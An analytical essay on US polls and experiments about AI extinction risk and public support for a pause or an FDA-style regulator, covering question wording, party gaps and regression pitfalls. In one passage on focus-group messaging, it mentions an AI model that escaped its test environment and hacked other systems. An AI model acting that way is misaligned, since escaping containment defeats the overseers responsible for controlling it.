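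In June, only 13% of adults put the probability of extinction at exactly zero, but in April 66% had called it "not at all likely". The June question covered a longer period than either period asked about in April, which probably explains part of the difference. But many people also seem willing to choose "not at all likely" for a danger they would put at 1% or even 5%. Elsey and Moss warn that respondents may not grasp what their percentages imply, and that other answer options could have produced quite different results.

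A small, informal poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* supports this warning. About 570 Americans estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates, perhaps because options such as "1–5%" made a low answer seem acceptable. A study that counts people as believers if their estimate is above 10%, say, would therefore find fewer believers with buttons than with a text box.

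People may also hide their real opinion for fear of looking unhinged or naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents in April what share of the population would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, since people may describe others more frankly than themselves. The mean guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents called it at least moderately likely themselves. Respondents may have understated their own belief slightly, but they may also have overestimated other people's.

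### Believing without giving AI priority

Three years later, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

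| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who believe AI will probably end the human species (2 / 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with 5% to 6% of other voters (4 / 73). This belief seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

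Rounding makes both rates uncertain. The 2% is the difference between two larger rounded figures, so its true value could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The rate could therefore be 4% to 11% among believers and 3% to 7% among everyone else, which means believers may not have been more likely to give AI priority.

Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. That may be right, but saying voters "don't care" is too strong. They could list only two issues, so a voter who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it. In another 2026 poll, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*.

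Expressing support for an AI pause in a survey also requires much less commitment than ranking AI above the cost of living. Someone who believes AI could cause human extinction could support a pause and still vote based on other issues. The weak link between belief and priority is therefore consistent with the link between belief and support for a pause, but it suggests that many believers wouldn't do much to bring one about.

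### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement covers both the belief that AI could cause extinction and the priority this risk should have, placing it "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Elsey and Moss estimated that most adults agreed with the statement in June 2023, but 26% disagreed. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, although most of them agreed. In April, however, younger people had been more likely than older people to think AI might cause extinction.

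In Rethink Priorities' follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked 1,101 Americans what they thought of the statement and why. They sorted the comments from the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fit more than one.

The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. One person wrote of AI, "It's not nuclear war bad". Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups expected humans to keep control of AI (9%), mentioned its benefits (9%), or thought it couldn't cause such harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

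The younger half of these respondents were more likely than the older half to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Many had climate change in mind. Young people may therefore take extinction from AI fairly seriously and still object to ranking it with dangers they consider more urgent. The researchers found this difference while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, so it needs confirmation.

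Only about 80 of the 1,101 people (7%) expressed disbelief in extinction in their comments, though others may have held the same view without writing it down. Some of these 80 still wanted someone to monitor AI carefully. Disagreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of disbelief, and an even poorer measure of opposition to restrictions.

The people who said "not yet" are especially relevant to a pause. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. A person who thinks the danger is real but a century away has little reason to support halting research for six months now. The period in an extinction question matters for this reason too, since a belief about the next 10 years should be more relevant to a pause than a belief about an unspecified future.

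The percentages come from an unweighted online sample. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion. Someone who rejects the statement simply because they find it alarmist may cite climate change as a respectable reason.

### Messages that raise perceived danger

To find out whether believing that AI could cause human extinction leads people to support a pause, researchers would need to change that belief in a randomly chosen group of participants and then compare the group's policy views with those of the other participants. They would first need to find a message that changes the belief.

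The largest experiments set out to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

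The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings also rose by 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and it remained higher than concern about extinction.

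These effects are small, and the question was ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone could give a higher rating after deciding that AI could end humanity, without expecting that it would. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the regressions they describe for those questions concern only immediate harms.

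Participants could support a petition for responsible AI development, and those in the second experiment also gave their views on AI governance and policies. But the article focuses on perceived risk and reports no results for either measure, so it offers no evidence on whether people who became more alarmed also wanted more restrictions.

Arguments had an even smaller effect in the AI Impacts poll. In its main round, 500 people estimated the chance of disaster, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One text was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it more compelling than most of the real arguments. In an earlier round, the texts included counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their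 estimate while 7 raised it. The poll included no policy questions.

Attending a talk about the dangers of AI may strengthen the belief that it could cause human extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk and discussion. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6, and stayed the same for 54.

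People who had known little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. But the audience was unusual, because its members had chosen to attend and their average estimate at the start was already about twice the national average of June 2023. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

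Kestin and Soares did not ask about a pause. Their closest question was whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Agreement had little room to grow, rising from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Their question told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. This gave it one advantage over most others, because the belief most relevant to a pause is what people think would happen without one.

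### Messages that prompt people to act

Campaigners want instead to find out what gets people to act. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. To that end, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

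Each person answered 15 questions in a format called maximum difference scaling. For each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The message about jobs scored highest, followed by the one about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth.

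This method measures only relative preference, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people keener to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single weak one could greatly lower the theme's result, as an odd message about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. People were also guessing what would move them to act, and their guesses may not match what they would do.

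Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure support for any policy, so their results don't show whether warnings about extinction increase support for a pause, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Someone might support a pause because they worry about extinction but find a message about their children's safety more likely to get them to sign a petition.

The risk of extinction may do little to increase support because extinction has no victims yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people became more concerned about AI after reading any of several stories about its harms, especially stories about identifiable individuals. Participants found those stories more vivid. Such stories are difficult to write about extinction, which nobody has experienced and which would affect everyone.

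A campaign can still include warnings of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. The most effective case for safety guardrails began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious found that this order worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The groups heard all three parts, so their reaction doesn't show how much the last one contributed.

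### Whether support for a pause follows

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to inform the public about existential risks, surveyed 300 Americans in groups of 50, before and after they read or watched a news item about AI. It asked directly about both of the open letter's proposals: a six-month pause by laboratories, and a government moratorium if the laboratories failed to arrange a pause quickly.

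| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| Laboratories should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a moratorium: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Government should impose a moratorium: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

Support for a pause by laboratories started at less than half the 51% that Elsey and Moss found in the same month, on the same recruitment website. The Observatory's respondents could answer "maybe", which many probably chose instead of "yes".

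An increase of 15 points from one news item is large, but the Observatory describes no control group. People who are asked the same question before and after watching a video that argues for one side can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. A control group that watched an unrelated video would have shown how much answers change without the news item.

Some of the news items also argued for a pause, as well as warning about extinction. Support was highest, with 54% saying yes to a pause by laboratories, after a CNN interview about why AI experiments "must be paused" and a CNBC interview about why AI "needs a six-month pause". These viewers may simply have accepted an expert's argument for the policy. Support fell only among those shown Fox News. Neither of the two Fox headlines mentions a pause, though one is about an AI pioneer who thought it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe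 out humanity. The fall could be chance, since each group had only about 50 people. But if fear of extinction raised support, the story about the pioneer should have raised it too.

An earlier Observatory study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, used a similar before-and-after design in the United States and the Netherlands but measured awareness of the danger instead of support for a moratorium.

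Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. In the AI Impacts poll, which compared people's answers before and after, only 20% moved towards seeing greater danger. The materials differed, but the contrast suggests that many people will report a change out of politeness even when their answers to a repeated question wouldn't show one.

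The best evidence on a pause comes from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans, including a control group, and randomly assigned the others to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Roniger then asked about a six-month pause and an FDA-style agency, using questions close to Elsey and Moss's.

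The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a pause.

In at least one randomised experiment, an article about AI catastrophe increased both perceived extinction risk and support for a pause, but this doesn't show that the first change caused the second. Suppose that, out of 100 readers, the article convinces 10 that extinction is likely and persuades 10 others to support a pause. Both averages rise, although nobody came to support a pause because of a new belief about extinction.

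Roniger looked for the cause by asking readers how the article made them feel. Those who felt more fear were more supportive of a pause, and those who felt more hope were less supportive. But she randomized only the articles, so this pattern may exist because readers already inclined to support a pause also frighten more easily. The feelings could also have affected support without changing what readers expected to happen. Nobody has yet shown that changing a person's belief about extinction changes their support for a pause.

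Her results for the agency are a reason not to take this for granted. All three articles increased support for it, with no significant differences between them. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, even though that article raised perceived risk the least. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, which may have mattered more than how much danger they saw. Roniger also notes that Republicans saw more risk than other people but supported regulation less.

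She urges caution about the whole study, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose the right statistical analysis. The study also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results.

In the four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people who read about an AI that could act autonomously saw AI as more harmful, but they did not become more supportive of restrictive policies. In all four, though, people who saw more harm also tended to favour more caution towards AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If perceived harm were the main cause of those correlations, raising it should have increased support for restrictions at least a little.

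The increase in perceived harm may have been too small to have a detectable effect on policy views. Participants also read about the abilities of one AI, which may have little bearing on how they want governments to treat AI as a whole. The experiments concerned harm in general, so a message that convinced people that AI could cause human extinction might have a different effect.

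## Why a pause and FDA-style regulation have different predictors

In April 2023, worry and belief in extinction clearly predicted support for a pause but not for an FDA-style agency. This may be because a pause stops some development, while an agency lets it continue under supervision. But Elsey and Moss gave respondents different information and answer choices for each policy, which could have changed which attitudes predicted support.

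### What respondents read

Other pollsters used their own versions of both questions. Between 3 and 6 April 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults for their views on a pause, after they had read that Elon Musk and other well-known technologists had called for one (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*). The table compares this question with the main questions on each policy from the first months of 2023.

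| Poll | Proposal | Arguments supplied | Possible answers | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, short version | Six-month pause on some AI development | None | Graded, or not sure | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, original wording | The same | For | Graded, or not sure | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, balanced version | The same | For and against | Graded, or not sure | 60% | 20% |
| Morning Consult | Pause on developing advanced AI | For, in earlier questions | Graded, or don't know | 56% | 21% |
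| Elsey and Moss | Pause on some AI research | For and against | Graded, neutral, or don't know | 51% | 25% |
| Monmouth University | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | None | Favour or oppose | 55% | 41% |
| Elsey and Moss | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | None | Yes, no, or don't know | 70% | 21% |

YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions of the question. (Elsey and Moss give the lowest result as 58%, probably because of rounding.) Adding the critics' argument that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research lowered support by only one point. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, the difference between any two versions is uncertain by around 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

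Elsey and Moss's lower figure of 51% is probably due more to the neutral answer, which a fifth of their respondents chose, than to neutral framing. YouGov's balanced version also included an opposing argument and still found 60% support. The neutral answer doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because among people who took a side, 75% supported a pause in YouGov's balanced version, compared with 67% in Elsey and Moss's survey.

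By the same measure, 77% of Elsey and Moss's respondents favoured an agency, but only 57% of Monmouth's did. So whether the agency looks more popular than the pause depends on which polls one compares.

### How a question can favour one predictor

Elsey and Moss's respondents read about an open letter and a dispute between technology leaders before answering the question about a pause. YouGov's original wording quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks". Someone who reads this will naturally think about how dangerous AI is. The agency question contained only a comparison with drugs and medical devices, which most people consider useful products that need testing. Belief that AI could cause extinction could plausibly affect answers about a pause more than answers about an agency.

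YouGov could have used its experiment to test this explanation by comparing how well fear of extinction predicted support under each wording. Its article doesn't include that comparison, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

The answer format matters too, because graded answers record how strongly people feel. In Morning Consult's poll, 46% of people with a postgraduate degree strongly supported a pause, compared with 29% of those with only a bachelor's. Including people who somewhat supported it narrows the gap from 17 points to about 10 (72% and 63%). A yes-or-no question would have shown only the smaller gap. If worry mostly turns mild supporters of a policy into strong ones, Elsey and Moss could have detected this effect for the pause but not for the agency.

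### Wanting rules without being alarmed

An FDA-style agency would let AI development continue, so people who want both AI's benefits and some protection can support it. The best evidence that this matters is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute advocates stronger oversight of AI, and it recruited respondents from opt-in online panels.

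In the survey, people chose between three policies, presented in three pairs. The first was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second was guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The third was a ban on building systems more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research shows that they would be safe. This ban is similar to the moratorium proposed in the 2023 letter, but it has no time limit.

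| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

At least 42% of voters (63% − 21%) preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't prefer it to guardrails. That is two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause may therefore want something done about AI but have no milder option to choose. In 2023, Elsey and Moss asked about each policy separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them.

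Regulation can also address ordinary problems that a pause wouldn't. A six-month halt to training more powerful models wouldn't stop existing chatbots from leaking personal data or scammers from using AI to imitate voices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, found that 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. Only 39% expected its overall impact on the country to be negative. So at least about 30% of adults expected harm to privacy without expecting AI to be bad for the country overall. These people have a reason to want rules, but researchers couldn't identify them by asking only whether AI will do more good or harm.

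In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's earlier survey, from February and March 2026, people who expected AI to have a more negative impact were more likely to say the government had done too little to regulate it. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of those who expected a very negative impact said this, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

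This large difference is in the same direction as the association that Elsey and Moss found between expected harm and support for an agency. But many people who were not pessimists also wanted more regulation. The very negative group made up 22% of adults and the evenly balanced group 32%, so each contributed about 18 percentage points to the 65% who said "too little" (0.22 × 83 and 0.32 × 57).

People who like AI or use it often still seem to want rules for it. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that most Americans, including those who most appreciate AI, strongly support more regulation. More than 70% wanted the right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. This right has little to do with catastrophe, and both regular users and novices supported it.

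People can also support regulation while believing that it has drawbacks. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults and found them receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the domestic regulations they considered. A memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress.

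Familiarity may be another attraction of the FDA model, since Americans already live with an agency that checks medicines, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) asked about a federal agency in September 2023 without mentioning the FDA, 62% supported it. Monmouth and Elsey and Moss included the comparison and found 55% and 70% support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred formal review to light-touch oversight in a question that likened the review to drug review, and 65% preferred required to voluntary review in a question that didn't mention drugs. The comparison doesn't appear to add much support, though none of these pollsters randomly varied it.

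### Wanting oversight from someone else

Some people who are alarmed about AI may also doubt a federal agency, which would further weaken the link between fear and support. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyzes a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND from March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents gave a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. They also said whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems.

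The researchers then modelled this choice, controlling for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Each extra point of importance given to oversight multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by 1.23 (e^0.208). For the US government, the figure was 1.12 (e^0.111). Someone who rated oversight five points higher would therefore have 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 1.7 times the odds of choosing the government.

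So people who care most about oversight seem to lean more towards international bodies than Washington. This is indirect evidence about an FDA-style agency, because operating AI systems is a different job from regulating them. But Fox News also found little agreement on who should regulate AI, even though eight in ten voters wanted it developed carefully (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

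### What the party differences show

In April 2023, party predicted support for an FDA-style agency but not for a pause. One possible explanation is that people pictured a voluntary pause. Elsey and Moss also suggested that some people may have had concerns about the FDA model in particular. Other polls make it possible to test both explanations.

| Poll (2023) | Policy | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
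|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | FDA-like agency | 70% | 56% | 36% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | Federal agency | 76% | 59% | 54% |
| Morning Consult, April | International agreement on the use of AI | 64% | 53% | 56% |
| Morning Consult, April | Pause on developing advanced AI | 58% | 48% | 61% |

Concerns about the FDA model can't be the main reason for the party gap, because the gap was 22 points in the Vanderbilt poll, which didn't mention the FDA. Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* also found a 15-point gap on creating a new federal agency for AI. The FDA comparison may still have put off some Republicans, since Monmouth found the widest gap, at 34 points. But Monmouth interviewed only 805 people, so its gap is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way.

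The answer format can't fully explain the different party results either. In April, Morning Consult asked the same people about the pause and the international agreement, using the same graded answers for both. Support for the agreement was 9 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, while support for the pause was 3 points higher among Republicans, which is within the margin of error.

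The idea that people pictured a voluntary pause is harder to test. Morning Consult described the pause as an action "to regulate" AI, which suggests some outside authority, and Republicans supported it anyway. But Morning Consult didn't tell respondents who would do the regulating. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey is more useful because some of its proposals mention the government or the law and others mention only companies.

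| Proposal (June 2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 84% | 83% |
| Formal safety review, which White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| Formal review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
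| Temporary legal ban on more powerful systems, over no regulation | 73% | 56% |
| Temporary legal ban on more powerful systems, over guardrails | 26% | 18% |

Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to agree that companies should hold back from building AI they can't control. When asked about a legal ban instead, the parties differed by 17 or 8 points, depending on the alternative offered. This fits the idea that a pause divides the parties less when people imagine companies stopping voluntarily. The question format may explain part of the contrast, though, because respondents could agree that companies should hold back without having to reject an alternative.

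But government involvement doesn't always divide the parties. Republicans were as likely as Democrats to support a formal review that White House officials were considering, and somewhat more likely to support tests for national security risks. Republicans may have been more comfortable with federal power in 2026, when a Republican was president, than in 2023, when a Democrat was. They may also care more about national security.

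Other recent polls give some support to the first possibility. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In summer 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). Both partisan gaps are much smaller than those in the 2023 polls about a federal agency.

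In the Annenberg surveys of June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This party gap may be less of an exception than it looks, because the answers are partly a judgement of the current administration. Democrats may have said "too little" more readily because they disapproved of the president.

Fear of AI would be a weaker predictor of support for an agency because views on government also matter. Someone who fears AI may oppose a federal agency if they doubt it could control the technology, and someone who is calm about AI may support one because they generally like regulators. Republicans appear to have had such doubts in 2023. Fox News found that 71% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats considered federal regulation of AI important, but the parties differed more on whether the government could do it properly.

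Elsey and Moss controlled for party, so the average gap between Democrats and Republicans can't explain why worry wasn't a robust predictor. But people within each party also differ in their views of government, which Elsey and Moss didn't measure. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, trust in government predicted support for slowing AI even after controlling for perceived risk. If people who distrust the government also worry more about AI, their opposition to a federal agency would hide some of the link between worry and wanting AI controlled.

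The evidence on age is less reliable. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the FDA-like agency, compared with just under half of older adults. Yet only 46% of the younger group worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, compared with 61% of people aged 55 and over. The least alarmed age group therefore seemed to want a regulator most. But about ten weeks later, YouGov found more concern among younger adults, with 60% of those under 30 at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Because the polls conflict, the age results don't establish whether alarm matters less to support for the agency than to support for the pause.

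### Policy polls in 2025 and 2026

Support for regulating AI remains high, although pollsters now word their questions quite differently. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from September and October 2025. The institute published the original open letter, so it has a stake in the results.

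| Survey | Position | Share who held it | Opposing position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | 12% opposed strong regulation |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | Not given |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 8% said too much |
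| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 8% said too much |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal review, likened to drug review | 68% | 20% preferred light-touch oversight |

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about as many people wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, as wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Since 73% of adults wanted heavy regulation and 64% wanted an immediate pause, at least 37% must have wanted both (73 + 64 − 100), so many people don't treat the two as alternatives.

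The rise of 2.5 percentage points between the Annenberg surveys could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 7.2. The centre's figures for independents are also uncertain, because its press release gives 72% as the share who said "too little" in the first survey, while its later report gives 61%.

The AI Policy Institute's summary is less reliable than its raw figures. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls party differences "negligible" and reports that the widest was 11 points, on export controls. But the institute's published results show a 12-point gap on drug-style review and a 17-point gap on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. The summary's chart of party differences omits both.

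None of the three organisations presents a regression showing which attitudes predict support for these policies. Annenberg comes closest by breaking down support by the impact people expect from AI, but it doesn't control for worry, beliefs about extinction or party. The Future of Life Institute adds only that people who knew more about AI tended to see both its upsides and its downsides, and to want tighter safeguards. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, so it could check how well concern predicts support for guardrails or a ban, but its report breaks down the policy answers by party, vote, age and gender instead.

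The 2023 results may also be a poor guide to newer proposals. A six-month pause ends on a fixed date, whatever researchers discover. A pause "until proven safe" works more like drug approval, because developers can't proceed until there is evidence of safety. People who want products tested and people who fear extinction could both support it, so its predictors may resemble those of either the six-month pause or FDA-style regulation.

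*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced a call to prohibit superintelligence, with signatories ranging from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. A voter who likes the pause but distrusts a new department, or the reverse, would have to accept or reject both.

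## Why weak associations appear and disappear

In the April 2023 survey, worry overlapped with expected harm, answers to each question were noisy, and few people were very worried. These statistical problems can make a weak association appear or disappear in a regression. But Elsey and Moss used the same respondents and attitude questions in both policy models, so the problems were practically identical in the two. They can't by themselves explain why worry and extinction belief clearly predicted support for a pause but not for an agency. That difference must come from the policies themselves or from how people answered the questions about them. People may, for example, want different things from a pause and from an agency.

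### How overlapping attitudes share the credit

For a regression with two predictors, a short formula gives the standardised coefficients. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two predictors with support for a policy, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The coefficient of the first predictor is:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the coefficient of the second predictor. As an invented example, suppose that support for an agency correlates at 0.45 with expected harm and at 0.30 with worry, and that harm and worry correlate at 0.55.

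Expected harm: (0.45 − 0.30 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.285 / 0.6975 = 0.41

Worry: (0.30 − 0.45 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.0525 / 0.6975 = 0.075

When a regression includes both expected harm and worry, the coefficient for expected harm is nine-tenths of its simple correlation with support, while the coefficient for worry is only a quarter of its simple correlation. Worried people tend to expect harm. Because worry correlates with expected harm at 0.55, and expected harm correlates with support at 0.45, we would expect a correlation of about 0.25 between worry and support (0.55 × 0.45) even if worry had no separate association with support. The coefficient for worry reflects only the amount by which its actual correlation, 0.30, exceeds this. If that correlation were 0.24, the coefficient would be −0.01.

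A change of 0.06 in one correlation is therefore enough to turn a small positive coefficient slightly negative. Sampling error alone could shift a correlation of 0.30 by about that much in a survey of 805 people, the size of Monmouth's poll.

The standard error of the coefficient, which measures its sampling uncertainty, is:

√[(1 − R²) / ((1 − r₁₂²) × (n − 3))]

R² is the share of variation that the model explains, here 0.21, and n is the number of respondents.

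| Respondents | Standard error | 95% interval for worry's coefficient of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,444 | 0.022 | 0.033 to 0.118 |
| 805 | 0.038 | 0.001 to 0.149 |

In the smaller survey, the interval for the association only just excludes zero. Elsey and Moss's models also included a third attitude and seven background characteristics, any of which could account for more of the association.

Researchers often check for overlap between predictors with the variance inflation factor, and many become concerned when it reaches 5 or 10. With two predictors it is 1 / (1 − r₁₂²), where r₁₂ is their correlation. In this example it is 1.4, so the standard error is 1.2 times as large (√1.4) as it would be if harm and worry were uncorrelated. The factor measures only this loss of precision, not how far a coefficient will fall when another predictor enters the model. Worry's coefficient can therefore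 fall by three-quarters when harm is added, even though the factor is only 1.4.

The US survey on slowing and banning AI shows the same thing with real data. Bullock and colleagues found an average variance inflation factor of 1.9 and concluded that overlap between predictors was not a concern. Support for bans correlates at −0.26 with trust in AI companies and at 0.64 with perceived risk, and trust and perceived risk correlate at −0.39 with each other. Putting these three figures into the formula gives trust in companies a coefficient of −0.01, so controlling for perceived risk alone removes nearly all of the association between trust and support for bans.

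An association can even reverse. People who said they trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), but the coefficient for the same question in the full model was 0.08.

If the result for worry in April 2023 was unclear because worry overlaps with expected harm, worry should correlate with support for an agency on its own, and that association should weaken once expected harm is added to the model. The results for trust show that this can easily happen. But worry and expected harm overlapped just as much in the model for the pause, yet worry still clearly predicted support. So worry must have had a stronger simple association with support for the pause than with support for an agency, or expected harm must have had a weaker one.

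### When the control is part of the effect

Believing that AI could cause extinction may lead people to expect more harm than good, and expecting harm may lead them to want an agency. The belief may also affect support directly:

extinction belief → expected harm → support for an agency

extinction belief → support for an agency

In this diagram, expected harm is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Controlling for it removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, calls this overcontrol bias. One of her examples is education, which may raise income partly by raising intelligence. A researcher who compares only adults of equal intelligence will probably underestimate how much education raises income.

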